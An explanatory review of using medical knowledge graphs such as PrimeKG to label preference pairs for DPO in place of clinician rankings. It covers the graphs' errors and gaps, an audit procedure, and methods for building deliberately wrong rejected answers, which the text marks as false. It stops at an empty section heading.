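# Preference pairs from medical knowledge graphs as a substitute for clinician judgement in direct preference optimisation

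## Why medical language models are trained on preferences, and why a graph might supply them

A medical language model is a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece) adapted for medical work, such as answering patients' questions or suggesting a diagnosis. Late in that adaptation, some developers train the model on preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Clinicians are the natural choice to mark the answers, but their time is scarce and costly, so some researchers use a medical knowledge graph to determine which answer is preferred. A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities such as drugs and diseases.

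### How a medical model learns

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large general corpus and acquires most of its knowledge, medical or otherwise. Wang, Ning and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey on Large Language Models from General Purpose to Medical Applications* that most medical groups start from an open general model and train it further, sometimes with an extra round of pretraining on medical text.

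In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers to medical questions. The training data contains no bad answers labelled as bad. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Zhongjing* that too much SFT with no further training may lead a model to memorise answers and generalise too confidently.

Preference training, the last stage, supplies the missing comparison between a chosen and a rejected answer. The prompt and chosen answer below adapt an example from *RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025); the rejected answer is invented.

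| Part of the pair | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | I feel sick and have been vomiting, with fever, diarrhoea and loose stools. What is going on? |
| Chosen answer | These symptoms suggest a problem in the gut, probably gastroenteritis. |
| Rejected answer | These symptoms suggest rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. |

DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It measures that change against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and needs no separate program to score answers.

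The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model on people's rankings of answers so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

### What a knowledge graph holds

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made up of a first entity, a relation and a second entity. Two examples are (Gastroenteritis, causes, Diarrhoea) and (Gastroenteritis, causes, Nausea). A path is a chain of triples that leads from one entity to another. These two triples make a path from diarrhoea through gastroenteritis to nausea, which records that one disease could explain both symptoms.

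A graph like this can be used to choose the preferred answer in the table's pair. Several of the patient's symptoms are one step away from gastroenteritis. If the graph links rhinitis only to a runny nose and a blocked nose, none of the patient's symptoms is one step away from rhinitis. The gastroenteritis answer is therefore labelled as preferred without a clinician looking at it, which produces a graph-derived pair.

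Four resources come up repeatedly in this field:

- The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), from the US National Library of Medicine, joins many medical vocabularies and gives the different names of one concept a single identifier.
- DrugBank covers drugs and what they act on; Cui, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Knowledge Graphs for Healthcare*, put it at about 7,400 entities and 366,000 edges (an edge is another name for a triple).
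- PrimeKG is much larger, with about 129,000 entities and 8.1 million edges of 30 types, among them links between diseases and their observable signs.
- The Human Phenotype Ontology is a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms, arranged from general to specific and linked to the diseases in which they occur.

Strictly speaking, the last of these is an ontology, a formal model of a field's concepts, usually arranged as a hierarchy. Cui and colleagues include ontologies in their review because builders of medical graphs often start from them.

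### Who ranked the answers before

Two Chinese models from 2023 are examples of what the graph would replace. For the 13-billion-parameter Zhongjing, Yang and colleagues had six annotators, all medical postgraduates or practising physicians, rank 20,000 of the model's outputs. The annotators ranked the competing answers to each question independently, and when two disagreed, an outside medical expert decided. The written criteria listed nine abilities in order of importance. Accuracy, patient safety and ethics came first, then understanding the question, clarity and asking the patient for missing information, then coherence, consistency and a warm tone.

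The other model is ClinicalGPT. To train its reward model, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also had people rank answers, using 10,000 questions from a Chinese medical forum. The paper calls these people only "human labelers", so it is unclear how much medical judgement the rankings contain. Both teams trained with PPO.

These are large collections by the standards of the field. The survey by Wang and colleagues tabulates the training data of 41 medical models and lists human preference data for only nine. The largest of the nine sets, Zhongjing's, has 20,000 items, compared with 470,000 for fine-tuning the same model. The survey attributes the shortage of public preference sets to the manual labelling or checking they typically need. For each Zhongjing ranking, at least two qualified readers worked through several long answers, and a third was needed when they disagreed. Yan and colleagues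 add that annotators apply inconsistent standards and bring subjective biases, so spending more on annotation does not necessarily produce better labels.

One cheap alternative is AI feedback, in which another language model supplies the preference labels. Yan and colleagues object that the labelling model also has knowledge gaps and invents facts, which matters more in medicine than in most fields. They have some evidence for this, since GPT-4o-mini, their main AI labeller, named the right disease in only 43% to 65% of cases across four sets of medical dialogues. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the objection is weaker for the much stronger models available now.

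Both of the 2023 teams already had knowledge graphs, but they used them as a source of facts and relied on people to rank answers. Yang and colleagues added entries from CMeKG, a Chinese medical graph, to the instructions for a language model that filtered out poor fine-tuning dialogues. For ClinicalGPT, Wang and colleagues used sentence templates to turn triples from three graphs into 100,000 question-answer pairs. For example, the triple (Cough, SymptomOf, Pneumonia) can become a question about the common symptoms of pneumonia, with cough in the answer. These pairs are SFT data because they contain no rejected answers. Using the graphs to rank answers as well was a fairly short step.

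### From product support to diagnosis

An early version of that step came from outside medicine. *Knowledgeable Preference Alignment for LLMs in Domain-specific Question Answering* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowPAT, a method tested on customers' questions about Huawei's cloud products. KnowPAT retrieves triples from a product graph by similarity of wording and puts them in the prompt. Triples retrieved this way can be irrelevant. For example, a question about resetting a MAC (a kind of network address) may retrieve a triple about the lipstick brand of the same name.

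To teach the model which triples to ignore, Zhang and colleagues generated three answers to every question, each from a different prompt. The first prompt included the best-matching triples, the second included none, and the third included the next-best batch, which often misled the model in their tests. They ranked the answers in that order, below a human-written answer. The graph affected the ranking only indirectly, through the triples in each prompt, and nobody checked the answers against it. KnowPAT also uses its own training objective, which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning, instead of DPO.

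Jiang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Infusion via KG-LLM Alignment*, brought the idea to medicine, and to DPO. The relevant part of their system is alignment with knowledge graph feedback, and it works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to a question that needs no reference answer.
2. A second language model, fine-tuned on about 100 hand-labelled examples, extracts triples from each answer.
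3. A program compares those triples with a graph that the same extractor has built from medical text, and scores the answer as log(*t* + *αe*), where *t* is the number of matching triples, *e* the number of matching entities and *α* a weight.
4. Answers with clearly different scores form pairs, the higher score marking the chosen answer. The program drops close calls, and also pairs whose chosen answer is repetitive.
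5. DPO trains the model on the pairs that remain.

The score has no term for statements that fail to match. An answer with five matching facts and one dangerous error would therefore score higher than one with two matching facts and no error. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, noting that because their graph is incomplete, they can hardly detect an error unless it contradicts something the graph contains.

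Graph feedback modestly improved the system's score on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. The score rose from 15.31 without the feedback to 15.44 with it on Chinese questions, and from 23.79 to 24.21 on English ones. Such overlap is a poor test of factual correctness, and the human evaluation looked better. Evaluators' rankings of 200 sampled outputs favoured the version with graph feedback on correctness, range of knowledge and freedom from invented facts.

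In 2025, Yan and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback (RLKGF), which uses no preference pairs. The graph serves as the reward model, and an answer's score depends on how strongly the graph connects the patient's symptoms to the disease the answer names. They then train the language model on these scores with PPO.

Other medical work from the same year eliminated human rankings without using a graph to replace them. *Clinical-R1* (2025) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice clinical questions, with rule-based rewards for accuracy, faithfulness and comprehensiveness. Such rules are easy to apply when there is an answer key, but a graph would be most useful for open-ended questions from patients, which have none.

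Few published studies have trained models on graph-derived pairs using DPO itself; the 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues is one. Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from PPO, other kinds of reinforcement learning, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which adds a preference term to ordinary fine-tuning and needs no reference model. Results from one method may not hold for another. For instance, PPO can use the size of a graph's score, whereas DPO uses only which of two answers ranked higher. A graph that ranks answers reliably but scores them noisily might therefore work well for DPO and badly for PPO.

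### The assumption, and its two parts

Yan and colleagues state an assumption that earlier work left implicit, that the reasoning behind human assessments "may potentially be replaced by reasoning pathways derived from Knowledge Graphs". This assumes both that the graph is medically correct and that clinicians base their preferences on correctness, and either claim could be wrong independently of the other.

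There are two reasons to doubt the first claim. Jiang and colleagues checked 200 samples of their extractor's output and found that a little over 85% of the triples were correct, so about one in seven was wrong. Omissions may matter as much. Yan and colleagues found that an existing Chinese medical graph contained only 53% of the links between diseases and symptoms in one of their dialogue sets. When a true fact is missing from the graph, a correct answer that relies on it gets no credit for it.

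A triple can also lose the context that made a statement acceptable. One triple in Jiang and colleagues' graph gives blood stasis as the cause of dysmenorrhoea (period pain). The reference answer to the same question attributes that explanation to traditional Chinese medicine, but the triple does not. A model rewarded for matching the triple would learn to present one tradition's account as fact.

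The second claim would be doubtful even with a perfect graph. Of the nine abilities on Zhongjing's list, triples bear directly on accuracy, and on patient safety where the graph records side effects or drug interactions. They have little bearing on clarity or tone. Another ability is asking the patient for missing information. A physician might well prefer an answer that holds back a diagnosis and asks how long the fever has lasted, but that answer would score lower if the graph were used to reward reaching the right disease. Jiang and colleagues also concede that their feedback encourages accurate medical knowledge even when it is not particularly relevant to the question, which few clinicians would want.

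The second claim may still hold in part. Zhongjing's annotators had instructions to put accuracy first and, when criteria conflicted, to follow the more important one. When only one answer contains a factual error, a sound graph should usually give the same preference as a careful clinician. The two are more likely to differ when both answers are factually acceptable, because the clinician still has a preference and the graph provides little basis for one. How well the substitution works therefore depends partly on the proportion of each kind of pair, which will vary with the task.

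The task in RLKGF is about as favourable as it could be. The model names one disease from a list of symptoms and is scored on whether the name is right, so the second claim barely matters. Yan and colleagues call their method a competitive alternative to RLHF, but they compared it with AI feedback, SFT and prompts containing graph facts, and trained no model on clinicians' rankings. Their experiments can support a claim about diagnostic accuracy, but they don't test whether clinicians would have chosen the same answers.

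## Choosing a medical knowledge graph and checking it for errors and gaps

Developers can use a graph to pick the better of two answers only where its facts are correct and cover the question. Whether they adopt an existing graph or build one from medical text, its accuracy can differ sharply between types of relation, so a single accuracy figure for the whole graph is not much use.

### What there is to choose from

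PrimeKG is the obvious example of a curated graph. It combines 20 existing resources and takes its edges between drugs and diseases from DrugCentral, a database whose curators work from regulatory records. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, count three kinds of these edges:

- 9,388 indications, where the drug is an approved treatment for the disease
- 30,675 contraindications, where the disease is a reason not to give the drug
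- 2,568 off-label uses, where doctors use the drug without formal approval for that disease

The main argument for using a curated graph is that someone has already checked its facts against an authoritative document. But curators cover some subjects thinly, and a program that extracts triples from papers can fill in more detail. In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) extracted 6,018 unique triples from about 26,000 open-access articles to build a graph about gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly. Extraction introduces errors, but each triple in their graph keeps a pointer to its source passage, which makes checking easier.

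A broad graph can connect subjects that a specialist graph does not, such as a heart drug and a kidney disease, but much of it may be irrelevant. The drug-disease edges above make up about 1% or less of PrimeKG, and a model that advises on medicines would hardly use the rest. A specialist graph is also small enough to check completely. At a minute per triple, one clinician could read the gastroparesis graph in about 100 hours.

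The types of relation in a graph probably matter more than its size. A diagnostic model needs links between diseases and symptoms, while a prescribing model needs links between drugs and diseases that cover indications, contraindications and off-label uses. If the developers load only the indications, every legitimate off-label use will look like an unsupported claim.

Contraindications may be the most useful facts to take from a graph, because language models seem to have learned them poorly. Rayeed and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models on multiple-choice questions with five options. Accuracy on indications rose from 31.5% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest (14 billion). Accuracy on contraindications stayed between 22% and 27%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. These are small models from 2024, and current ones presumably do better. But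 the likely cause is that the text models are trained on mentions contraindications less often. For the same drug, the odds that Wikipedia or PubMed abstracts mention a given indication are about twice the odds for a given contraindication.

Developers also need to know how recent a graph is and where its facts came from. *Improving Biomedical Knowledge Graph Quality* (Cortes, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 biomedical graphs on 27 yes-or-no criteria, including sources, documentation and updates. Even with partial compliance counted as a pass, only one graph, RTX-KG2, met every criterion, and only three met all five criteria on updates and versions. Versions matter because a graph's contents change. The paper cites a study of the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of gene functions, in which a decade of revisions substantially changed how researchers would interpret the same experiments.

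These scores measure documentation, and the reviewers did not check whether the edges were true. A good source database does not guarantee a good graph either, because two graphs can import it differently. ROBOKOP and the Monarch graph, for example, share some sources but often take different tables from them.

### Four kinds of fault

A medical knowledge graph can contain false edges. PrimeKG, for example, lists the anticoagulant fondaparinux as contraindicated in heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, a dangerous immune reaction to another anticoagulant, heparin. *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that fondaparinux is a standard treatment for that condition. A program relying on this edge would mark down an answer that appropriately recommends the drug.

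A missing edge is a true fact that the graph does not contain. The antibiotic ciprofloxacin can worsen myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. If a graph has no edge between the two, a program may treat recommending the drug to someone with the disease as harmless. A missing edge can also lead the program to label a correct answer as the rejected one in a preference pair.

Sometimes a fact is in the graph but under another name. Rayeed and colleagues note that PrimeKG often records a subtype, such as adult-onset myasthenia gravis, where ordinary medical text names only the parent disease. An exact search for "myasthenia gravis" could return nothing.

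Du and colleagues tested how an incomplete list of facts affects a language model's answers. They asked it yes-or-no questions about three kinds of relation, with the relevant PrimeKG edges in the prompt. The model recognised 91% of the true relations when the lists were complete, but only 48% when each list was limited to 12 edges. It apparently treated a relation's absence from the list as evidence that the relation was false. A warning that the list might be incomplete helped with only one of the three kinds of question.

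A correct edge can become outdated when medical guidance changes. Until 2016, US labels for the diabetes drug metformin ruled it out for many patients with modestly raised creatinine, a blood marker of poor kidney function. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then relaxed the restriction to allow metformin for many patients with mild or moderate kidney impairment. Preference pairs built from a graph that uses the older labels would still penalise an answer that follows the newer ones.

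The fourth fault is an edge that holds only for some patients. A triple records two entities and a relation, but not the dose, the patient's kidney function or the stage of disease. Du and colleagues describe an 83-year-old woman in intensive care who is receiving the antibiotic vancomycin. Her creatinine is 4.3 to 4.4 mg/dL, which indicates severe kidney impairment. PrimeKG lists kidney disease as a contraindication to vancomycin, so the expected answer in their test is that she should not have it. In practice, doctors often give vancomycin to such patients, adjusting the dose and monitoring the level in the blood. This is better advice than never giving the drug, but a triple cannot record that advice.

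Updating a graph does not restore conditions that its triples leave out. The current rule for metformin depends on a threshold of kidney function, so an edge that simply marks the drug as contraindicated in kidney disease would be too strict for some patients. Fonseka and Jha partly address this by attaching to each triple closely related triples from the same passage. This restores some of the surrounding facts, but it would preserve a dose limit or threshold only if the extractor had captured it in a triple.

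### Comparing PrimeKG with hospital prescribing

Du and colleagues also tested PrimeKG's drug-disease edges against what doctors prescribed in 183,950 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from a Boston hospital. If doctors generally follow the facts in the graph, patients with a disease should receive the drugs indicated for it more often than other patients do, and the contraindicated drugs less often.

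For each pair of drug and condition, they calculated the log odds ratio log(*ad*/*bc*), where *a* is the number of admissions with both the condition and the drug, *b* the number with only the condition, *c* the number with only the drug, and *d* the number with neither. It is positive when patients with the condition receive the drug more often than patients without it, negative when they receive it less often, and zero when they receive it equally often.

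| Pairs in PrimeKG | Mean log odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Indications | +1.13 |
| Contraindications | +0.12 |
| Pairs with no label | +0.08 |

Assuming natural logarithms, +1.13 means that the odds of receiving the drug were about three times as high for patients with the condition, so prescribing strongly supported the indications as a group. The average for contraindications should have been well below zero, but it was slightly above zero and statistically indistinguishable from the average for unlabelled pairs. Doctors at this hospital were not avoiding the drugs that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated.

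Because an average can hide a mix of good and bad edges, Du and colleagues split the patients into two halves and kept the individual edges whose pattern held in both. They found 649 contraindications that prescribing supported and 1,817 that it contradicted. The patterns replicated in 97.6% and 96.3% of cases respectively, compared with 50% expected by chance. The fondaparinux edge, which they call a clear error, is among the 1,817.

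Of the 2,466 edges with a stable pattern, nearly three in four went in the wrong direction. But these edges are only about 8% of PrimeKG's contraindications. The audit leaves the others unclassified, and many may concern drugs or diseases too rare in one hospital to test.

### How far prescribing can test a contraindication

Deleting all 1,817 edges would be a mistake. Doctors sometimes knowingly give a contraindicated drug, under close monitoring, because the alternatives are worse. In those cases the edge is a legitimate warning even though the records seem to contradict it.

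General sickness also distorts the comparison, because sicker patients have more diagnoses and receive more drugs, which raises the log odds ratio for almost any pair. The unlabelled pairs partly correct for this, since general sickness affects them too. They correct poorly for the fact that a drug's contraindications are often closely related to the disease it treats. For instance, a heart drug may be dangerous in one heart condition, but patients with that condition are more likely than average to have another condition that the drug treats.

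A count over whole admissions also does not separate drugs given before a diagnosis from drugs given after it. For example, patients develop heparin-induced thrombocytopenia because they have received heparin, and doctors stop the drug when they recognise the reaction. The count would probably still make heparin look like a drug that doctors favour for the condition, although it is contraindicated.

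The split into halves guards against chance but not against any of these problems, because a bias that affects the whole hospital will appear in both halves and replicate.

Most of these biases make true contraindications look contradicted, so 1,817 probably overstates the number of wrong edges. The 649 corroborated edges are more believable, but still not certain. For example, a drug used mainly by older men will look "avoided" in pregnancy whether or not it is harmful then.

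Errors in matching records to the graph could also be mistaken for errors in the graph itself. Du and colleagues linked hospital diagnosis codes to PrimeKG partly through synonyms and broader parent terms. The newer version of their mapping links about a fifth of the mapped codes through a parent term. They also found 21 codes whose meaning depends on the edition of the coding system. For example, E8341 means a transport accident in one edition and a high magnesium level in the next.

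Drug labels provide a separate check, which suggests that part of the problem is PrimeKG's definition of a contraindication. Rayeed and colleagues searched the full FDA labels of 472 drugs for a sample of PrimeKG's edges and found only 22.9% of the sampled contraindications. That alone is weak evidence of error, since the same search found only 23.7% of the indications, which prescribing supports. Differences in wording, such as the use of subtypes, could explain much of the shortfall.

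The label section headed "Contraindications" is more informative, because the search found only 2.6% of the PrimeKG contraindications there. Four annotators read that section for 50 of the contraindications the search had not found. They reached a majority verdict on 49, and in 45 of those the condition was absent from the section. The annotators also classified sentences from the reference texts that mentioned one of PrimeKG's contraindications. More than 80% were warnings or precautions, and only 10% to 11% were outright prohibitions.

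This could explain much of the +0.12. If most of the edges are really warnings, a doctor who prescribes the drug carefully is not contradicting them. Developers could then use these edges to favour answers that mention the risk, but not to mark an answer wrong for recommending the drug.

The same ambiguity affects another of Du and colleagues' results. Without the graph, their language model scored 0.925 on indications but only 0.537 on yes-or-no questions about contraindications, where 0.5 is chance. Adding the relevant edges to the prompt raised the contraindications score to 0.958. The answer key also came from PrimeKG, so this gain measures agreement with the graph. The low score without the graph may mean that the model lacked the facts, or that some of the graph's edges are wrong.

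Du and colleagues then repeated the test separately on corroborated and contradicted contraindications. Supplying the edges shifted the model's score by similar amounts, 0.104 for the corroborated ones and 0.130 for the contradicted ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. Because the edges were placed in the prompt, this result does not show what a model would learn from training on pairs built from them.

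### Extracted graphs and automatic repair

Graphs extracted from text have a different pattern of errors. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of building a diabetes graph from research papers. One used Qwen3-32B, a general language model, and the other used GraphMERT, a model of only 80 million parameters that they trained on the papers and a small starting graph from UMLS.

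Language models scored each graph on two measures. FActScore is the share of triples that the source text supports. ValidityScore is the share that use their relation correctly, for example by giving a part of the body as a "finding site".

| Measure, with Qwen3-32B as judge | GraphMERT | Qwen3-32B graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triples before cleaning | 138,201 | 515,460 |
| FActScore | 69.8% | 40.2% |
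| ValidityScore | 68.7% | 43.0% |
| Triples after cleaning | 96,020 | 221,632 |
| FActScore after cleaning | 76.9% | 55.6% |

Many of the general model's errors came from misusing relations. It gave "urban area" as the finding site of diabetes, and linked diabetes to mammography because the two appeared in the same abstract. GraphMERT's errors were more often vague or incomplete entities, though it also overstated causal links. One of its triples lists diabetes as a cause of tuberculosis, when diabetes only raises the risk.

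Deleting the triples that the judge labelled invalid improved both graphs, but nearly a quarter of GraphMERT's remaining triples still lacked support in the source text. Deletion also creates missing edges when the judge mislabels true triples as invalid.

The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced Qwen3-32B, the ValidityScore of the general model's graph rose from 43.0% to 66.0%. The score of the starting graph from UMLS rose from 53.4% to 82.5%, moving it from well below GraphMERT's graph to slightly above it. GraphMERT's graph beat the general model's under both judges, so that comparison is fairly secure, but the percentages are not a reliable estimate of how many facts a clinician would accept.

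Fonseka and Jha check triples by training on them. They fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on questions made from every triple in a graph, then test it on a second question about each one. A language model judges every failure and assigns it one of three causes:

- The triple is invalid, so the program removes it.
- The question is bad, so the program writes a new one.
- The triple and question are both sound, so the model needs more training on that fact.

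If the model still fails after three rounds of extra training, a second judge reviews the triple. The program may then remove it from the test set, either as invalid or as valid but unlearnable. Training at this stage uses SFT, followed by reinforcement learning, and does not use DPO.

The repaired models reached 100% accuracy, but only on the questions that remained after these removals and corrections, so the result is no evidence that the graph is free of errors. The judge also reviews only the triples that the model gets wrong. If a model has learned a false triple from its training questions, its answer to the test question will match the graph, and the judge will never review that triple. Sorting failures by cause is still useful, because it stops developers from training harder on a false fact.

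### An audit by relation type

The procedure below combines checks from these studies with ordinary sampling. None of the studies ran it as a whole.

1. **Fix the version and the relations.** Record the graph's release date and sources, and keep only the relations that the preference pairs will use.
2. **Define each relation.** Read a few dozen edges beside their original sources and write down what the relation means in practice. For contraindications, separate prohibitions from warnings.
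3. **Sample each relation separately.** Have two clinicians independently judge about 200 edges per relation as true, false, outdated or true only for some patients, with a third to settle disagreements. A pooled sample would not do. Of 200 drug-disease edges drawn at random from PrimeKG, about 144 would be contraindications and only 12 off-label uses.
4. **Look for gaps from outside the graph.** Collect true facts from current labels, guidelines and the kinds of question the model will face, then count how many the graph contains. Search for synonyms, parent diseases and subtypes as well as exact names.
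5. **Use prescribing records to set priorities.** Send the edges that practice contradicts to clinicians first, and let them decide which to delete.
6. **Decide relation by relation.** Keep a relation, restrict it to the edges that clinicians have checked, or drop it. Repeat the audit when the graph changes.

If a sample of 200 edges has an observed accuracy of 85%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. A sample of this size is enough to tell a good relation from a poor one, but it will not reveal every dangerous edge. Where one false edge could cause serious harm, clinicians should check all the edges that the preference pairs will use.

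For three relations, the sampling step takes 1,200 short judgements, plus the work of resolving disagreements. Zhongjing's annotators ranked 20,000 long answers, so the audit would still save most of the clinicians' time.

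## Writing preference pairs from the graph's facts and paths

Once a relation has passed its audit, developers can write preference pairs directly from its triples. A true fact goes into the chosen answer and an altered version of it goes into the rejected one, so the graph settles the content of both before the model in training has written a word. (The alternative is to let the model write several answers and rank them with the graph.)

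Most of the difficulty is in producing the altered version. A graph supplies many true facts but very few false statements, so a program has to generate a false statement, with some basis for labelling it false.

### Replacing one entity

The simplest method keeps two parts of a triple and replaces the third. For example, (Metformin, indicated for, Type 2 diabetes) might become (Metformin, indicated for, Asthma). Drawing the replacement from the whole graph often produces nonsense, such as metformin as a treatment for the left kidney, which a model can reject without any information about metformin.

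*HiddenPathQA* (2026), a general-knowledge benchmark that involves no medical training or DPO, addresses this problem by restricting the replacements. Each wrong option has the same type as the right answer and lies within three steps of it in Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. The options are then similar in type and subject, and only the chain of facts in the question separates them. The team also read the questions to confirm that the wrong options were plausible but clearly wrong. This was feasible for 1,055 questions, but a training set can easily be ten times larger.

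### From a triple to a finished pair

Take the triple (Spironolactone, contraindicated in, Hyperkalaemia). Spironolactone is a drug that doctors often prescribe for heart failure. Hyperkalaemia is an excess of potassium in the blood, which can stop the heart, and spironolactone can make it worse because it causes the kidneys to retain potassium. A developer could turn the triple into a pair like this:

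1. **Confirm what the edge means.** US labelling lists hyperkalaemia as a contraindication to spironolactone, so this edge is a prohibition and not just a warning.
2. **Find a fact that pulls the other way.** The triple (Spironolactone, indicated for, Heart failure) gives the model a reason to prescribe the drug.
3. **Describe a patient.** The prompt gives a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L and leaves out the word "hyperkalaemia", so the model has to recognise the condition. The triple contains no threshold, and the developer must take one from elsewhere. A value of 6.2 is well above the usual upper limit of about 5, which avoids arguments about borderline cases.
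4. **Write the chosen answer** from the two true triples.
5. **Write the rejected answer** by replacing hyperkalaemia with another condition and letting the advice follow from the false triple.

| Part of the pair | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt | My patient has heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction. Her potassium is 6.2 mmol/L. Should I start spironolactone? |
| Chosen answer | No. Spironolactone is a standard treatment for heart failure. It is contraindicated in hyperkalaemia, and her potassium of 6.2 mmol/L is high. |
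| Easy rejected answer | Yes. Spironolactone is a standard treatment for heart failure. It is contraindicated in hay fever, but she has no sign of that. |
| Hard rejected answer | Yes. Spironolactone is a standard treatment for heart failure. It is contraindicated in hypokalaemia, but her potassium of 6.2 mmol/L is not low. |

Hay fever has nothing to do with potassium or the heart, so even a small model probably gives the easy answer a low probability already. Hypokalaemia, a shortage of potassium, is much closer to hyperkalaemia, since the two are the same type of entity and would sit side by side in most disease hierarchies. The rest of the hard answer's reasoning is true, including the remark that her potassium is not low, but it ends in a dangerous prescription.

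The program can safely label both answers as rejected because each recommends a drug that a recorded edge rules out for this patient. It doesn't have to infer anything from a gap in the graph.

The chosen answer is thin. A clinician would add that a potassium of 6.2 mmol/L needs urgent attention, but neither triple covers that. If a language model adds this advice while writing the answer, the graph can't be used to check it.

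### Swapping a label for its sibling

Medical vocabularies often arrange their terms in a hierarchy, and terms with the same parent make convenient wrong answers. *EPPC-OASIS* (Fodeh, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to labelling messages between patients and their care teams. The model has to find each kind of communication in a message, assign it one of 9 broad codes and one of 34 narrower sub-codes, and copy out the words that support the label.

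Human annotators supplied the chosen answer in every pair. A program then made the rejected answer by damaging a copy of it in one of three equally likely ways:

- deleting one of the annotations
- replacing a sub-code with an incorrect one from under the same code
- lengthening or shortening the supporting quotation so that it no longer matched

The hierarchy therefore determines only some of the wrong answers, so the pairs are not fully graph-derived. Fodeh and colleagues made the pairs to train models with DPO and similar methods, for comparison with their own method, which adds information from the hierarchy to SFT.

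DPO on these pairs made almost no difference to F1, which combines the share of true labels that the model finds with the share of its labels that are true. For code and sub-code together, F1 was 74.8% with DPO and 74.9% with SFT. When the quotation also had to match, F1 was 60.8% with DPO and 60.4% with SFT, a gap smaller than the variation between SFT runs. The SFT model still confused neighbouring labels in about 29% of test examples, so there was room to improve. DPO may have helped so little because only a third of the corruptions targeted that mistake. The training set was also small, at 607 examples.

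Sibling swaps are riskier with drugs than with message labels. Eplerenone, a close relative of spironolactone, acts on the same receptor and is also contraindicated in hyperkalaemia. A program that swapped one drug for the other in the triple above would produce a true statement and mark it as false. Siblings share many properties, which makes them plausible wrong answers but also means they are often right. The method is safest where siblings are mutually exclusive, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes as the diagnosis for one patient.

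### Breaking one step of a path

An answer that explains its reasoning can draw on a whole path. Three triples explain why spironolactone raises potassium:

- (Spironolactone, blocks, Aldosterone receptor)
- (Aldosterone receptor, promotes, Potassium excretion)
- (Potassium excretion, lowers, Blood potassium)

The chosen answer follows the path unchanged. For the rejected answer, the program changes one step, for instance by replacing "promotes" with "reduces" in the middle triple. Blocking the receptor would then increase excretion and lower the patient's potassium, so the drug would appear to be a good choice.

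The program can carry the mistake through to a wrong conclusion, as here, or keep the faulty step but still end with the correct conclusion. If the conclusion changes, the model can learn to prefer the chosen answer from its last line and ignore the reasoning. The answers differ only in the faulty step when both end by advising against spironolactone.

*Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (2026) covers the first half of this method, the intact path. It describes a travel model trained by supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains written reasoning taken from the graph path that generated the question, and the wrong options come from nearby entities in the graph. To make a preference pair, a developer could use this reasoning as the chosen answer and a broken copy of it as the rejected one.

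Longer paths make the chosen answer less reliable. If each step had the 85% accuracy of Jiang and colleagues' extracted triples and errors were independent, all three steps of a path would be correct only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). Altering a step to create the rejected answer can also fail, because many drugs work in more than one way and the altered step may describe another real mechanism.

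### Walking the graph from a fixed starting point

Replacing an entity or breaking a step requires the program to make up a false statement. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, avoid this by taking the wrong answers from the same document as the right ones. Thomson is a family of language models from Thomson Reuters, built mainly for legal, tax and news work. Its developers made the pairs in three steps and used them in DPO:

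1. A language model extracts a small graph from one document, using a fixed list of entity types and relations.
2. A program picks a starting entity, called the anchor, and follows a fixed route through the graph. The route collects some entities as the facts of the question and others as its correct answer.
3. The collected entities become an instruction, an input and a reference answer.

The rejected answer consists of entities of the same type as the correct answer that appear in the same graph but not on the path. Chen and colleagues describe these entities as "up to extraction error, wrong by construction".

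They sketch how this could work for a clinical case report. The path starts at the diagnosis and collects the symptoms and test results linked to it. The diagnosis is then left out of the question. If the report also mentions that the patient has gout, gout could be used as the wrong answer to a question about the cause of her rash.

Their full example is a legal one, about whether prosecutors can claim qualified immunity, a protection from being sued, for things they did during an investigation. The route collects the rules that a court opinion links directly to this issue and a rule that the court applied to the same facts. The rejected answer contains two other rules from the opinion, about whether the county and the prosecutors' office can be held responsible.

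Those two rejected rules are correct statements of law that don't answer this question, so the pair trains the model for relevance rather than truth. That could correct a weakness of Jiang and colleagues' graph feedback, which also rewarded irrelevant facts.

Which rules are chosen depends heavily on the route the program follows through the graph. One of the three rules in the chosen answer has no direct link to the issue, and the program collected it only because the court applied it to the facts. If the program had followed only direct links, that rule would have remained a candidate for rejection, although Chen and colleagues consider it the rule that frames the whole question.

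"Wrong by construction" is also too strong for medicine. A case report might mention a suitable drug that the doctors could not obtain. That drug would not be on a path from the diagnosis to the treatments given, so the program could mark it as wrong even though it would have worked. Chen and colleagues mixed these pairs with many other kinds of preference data, so there is no separate measurement of how well the pairs train a model.

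### How missing edges mislabel pairs

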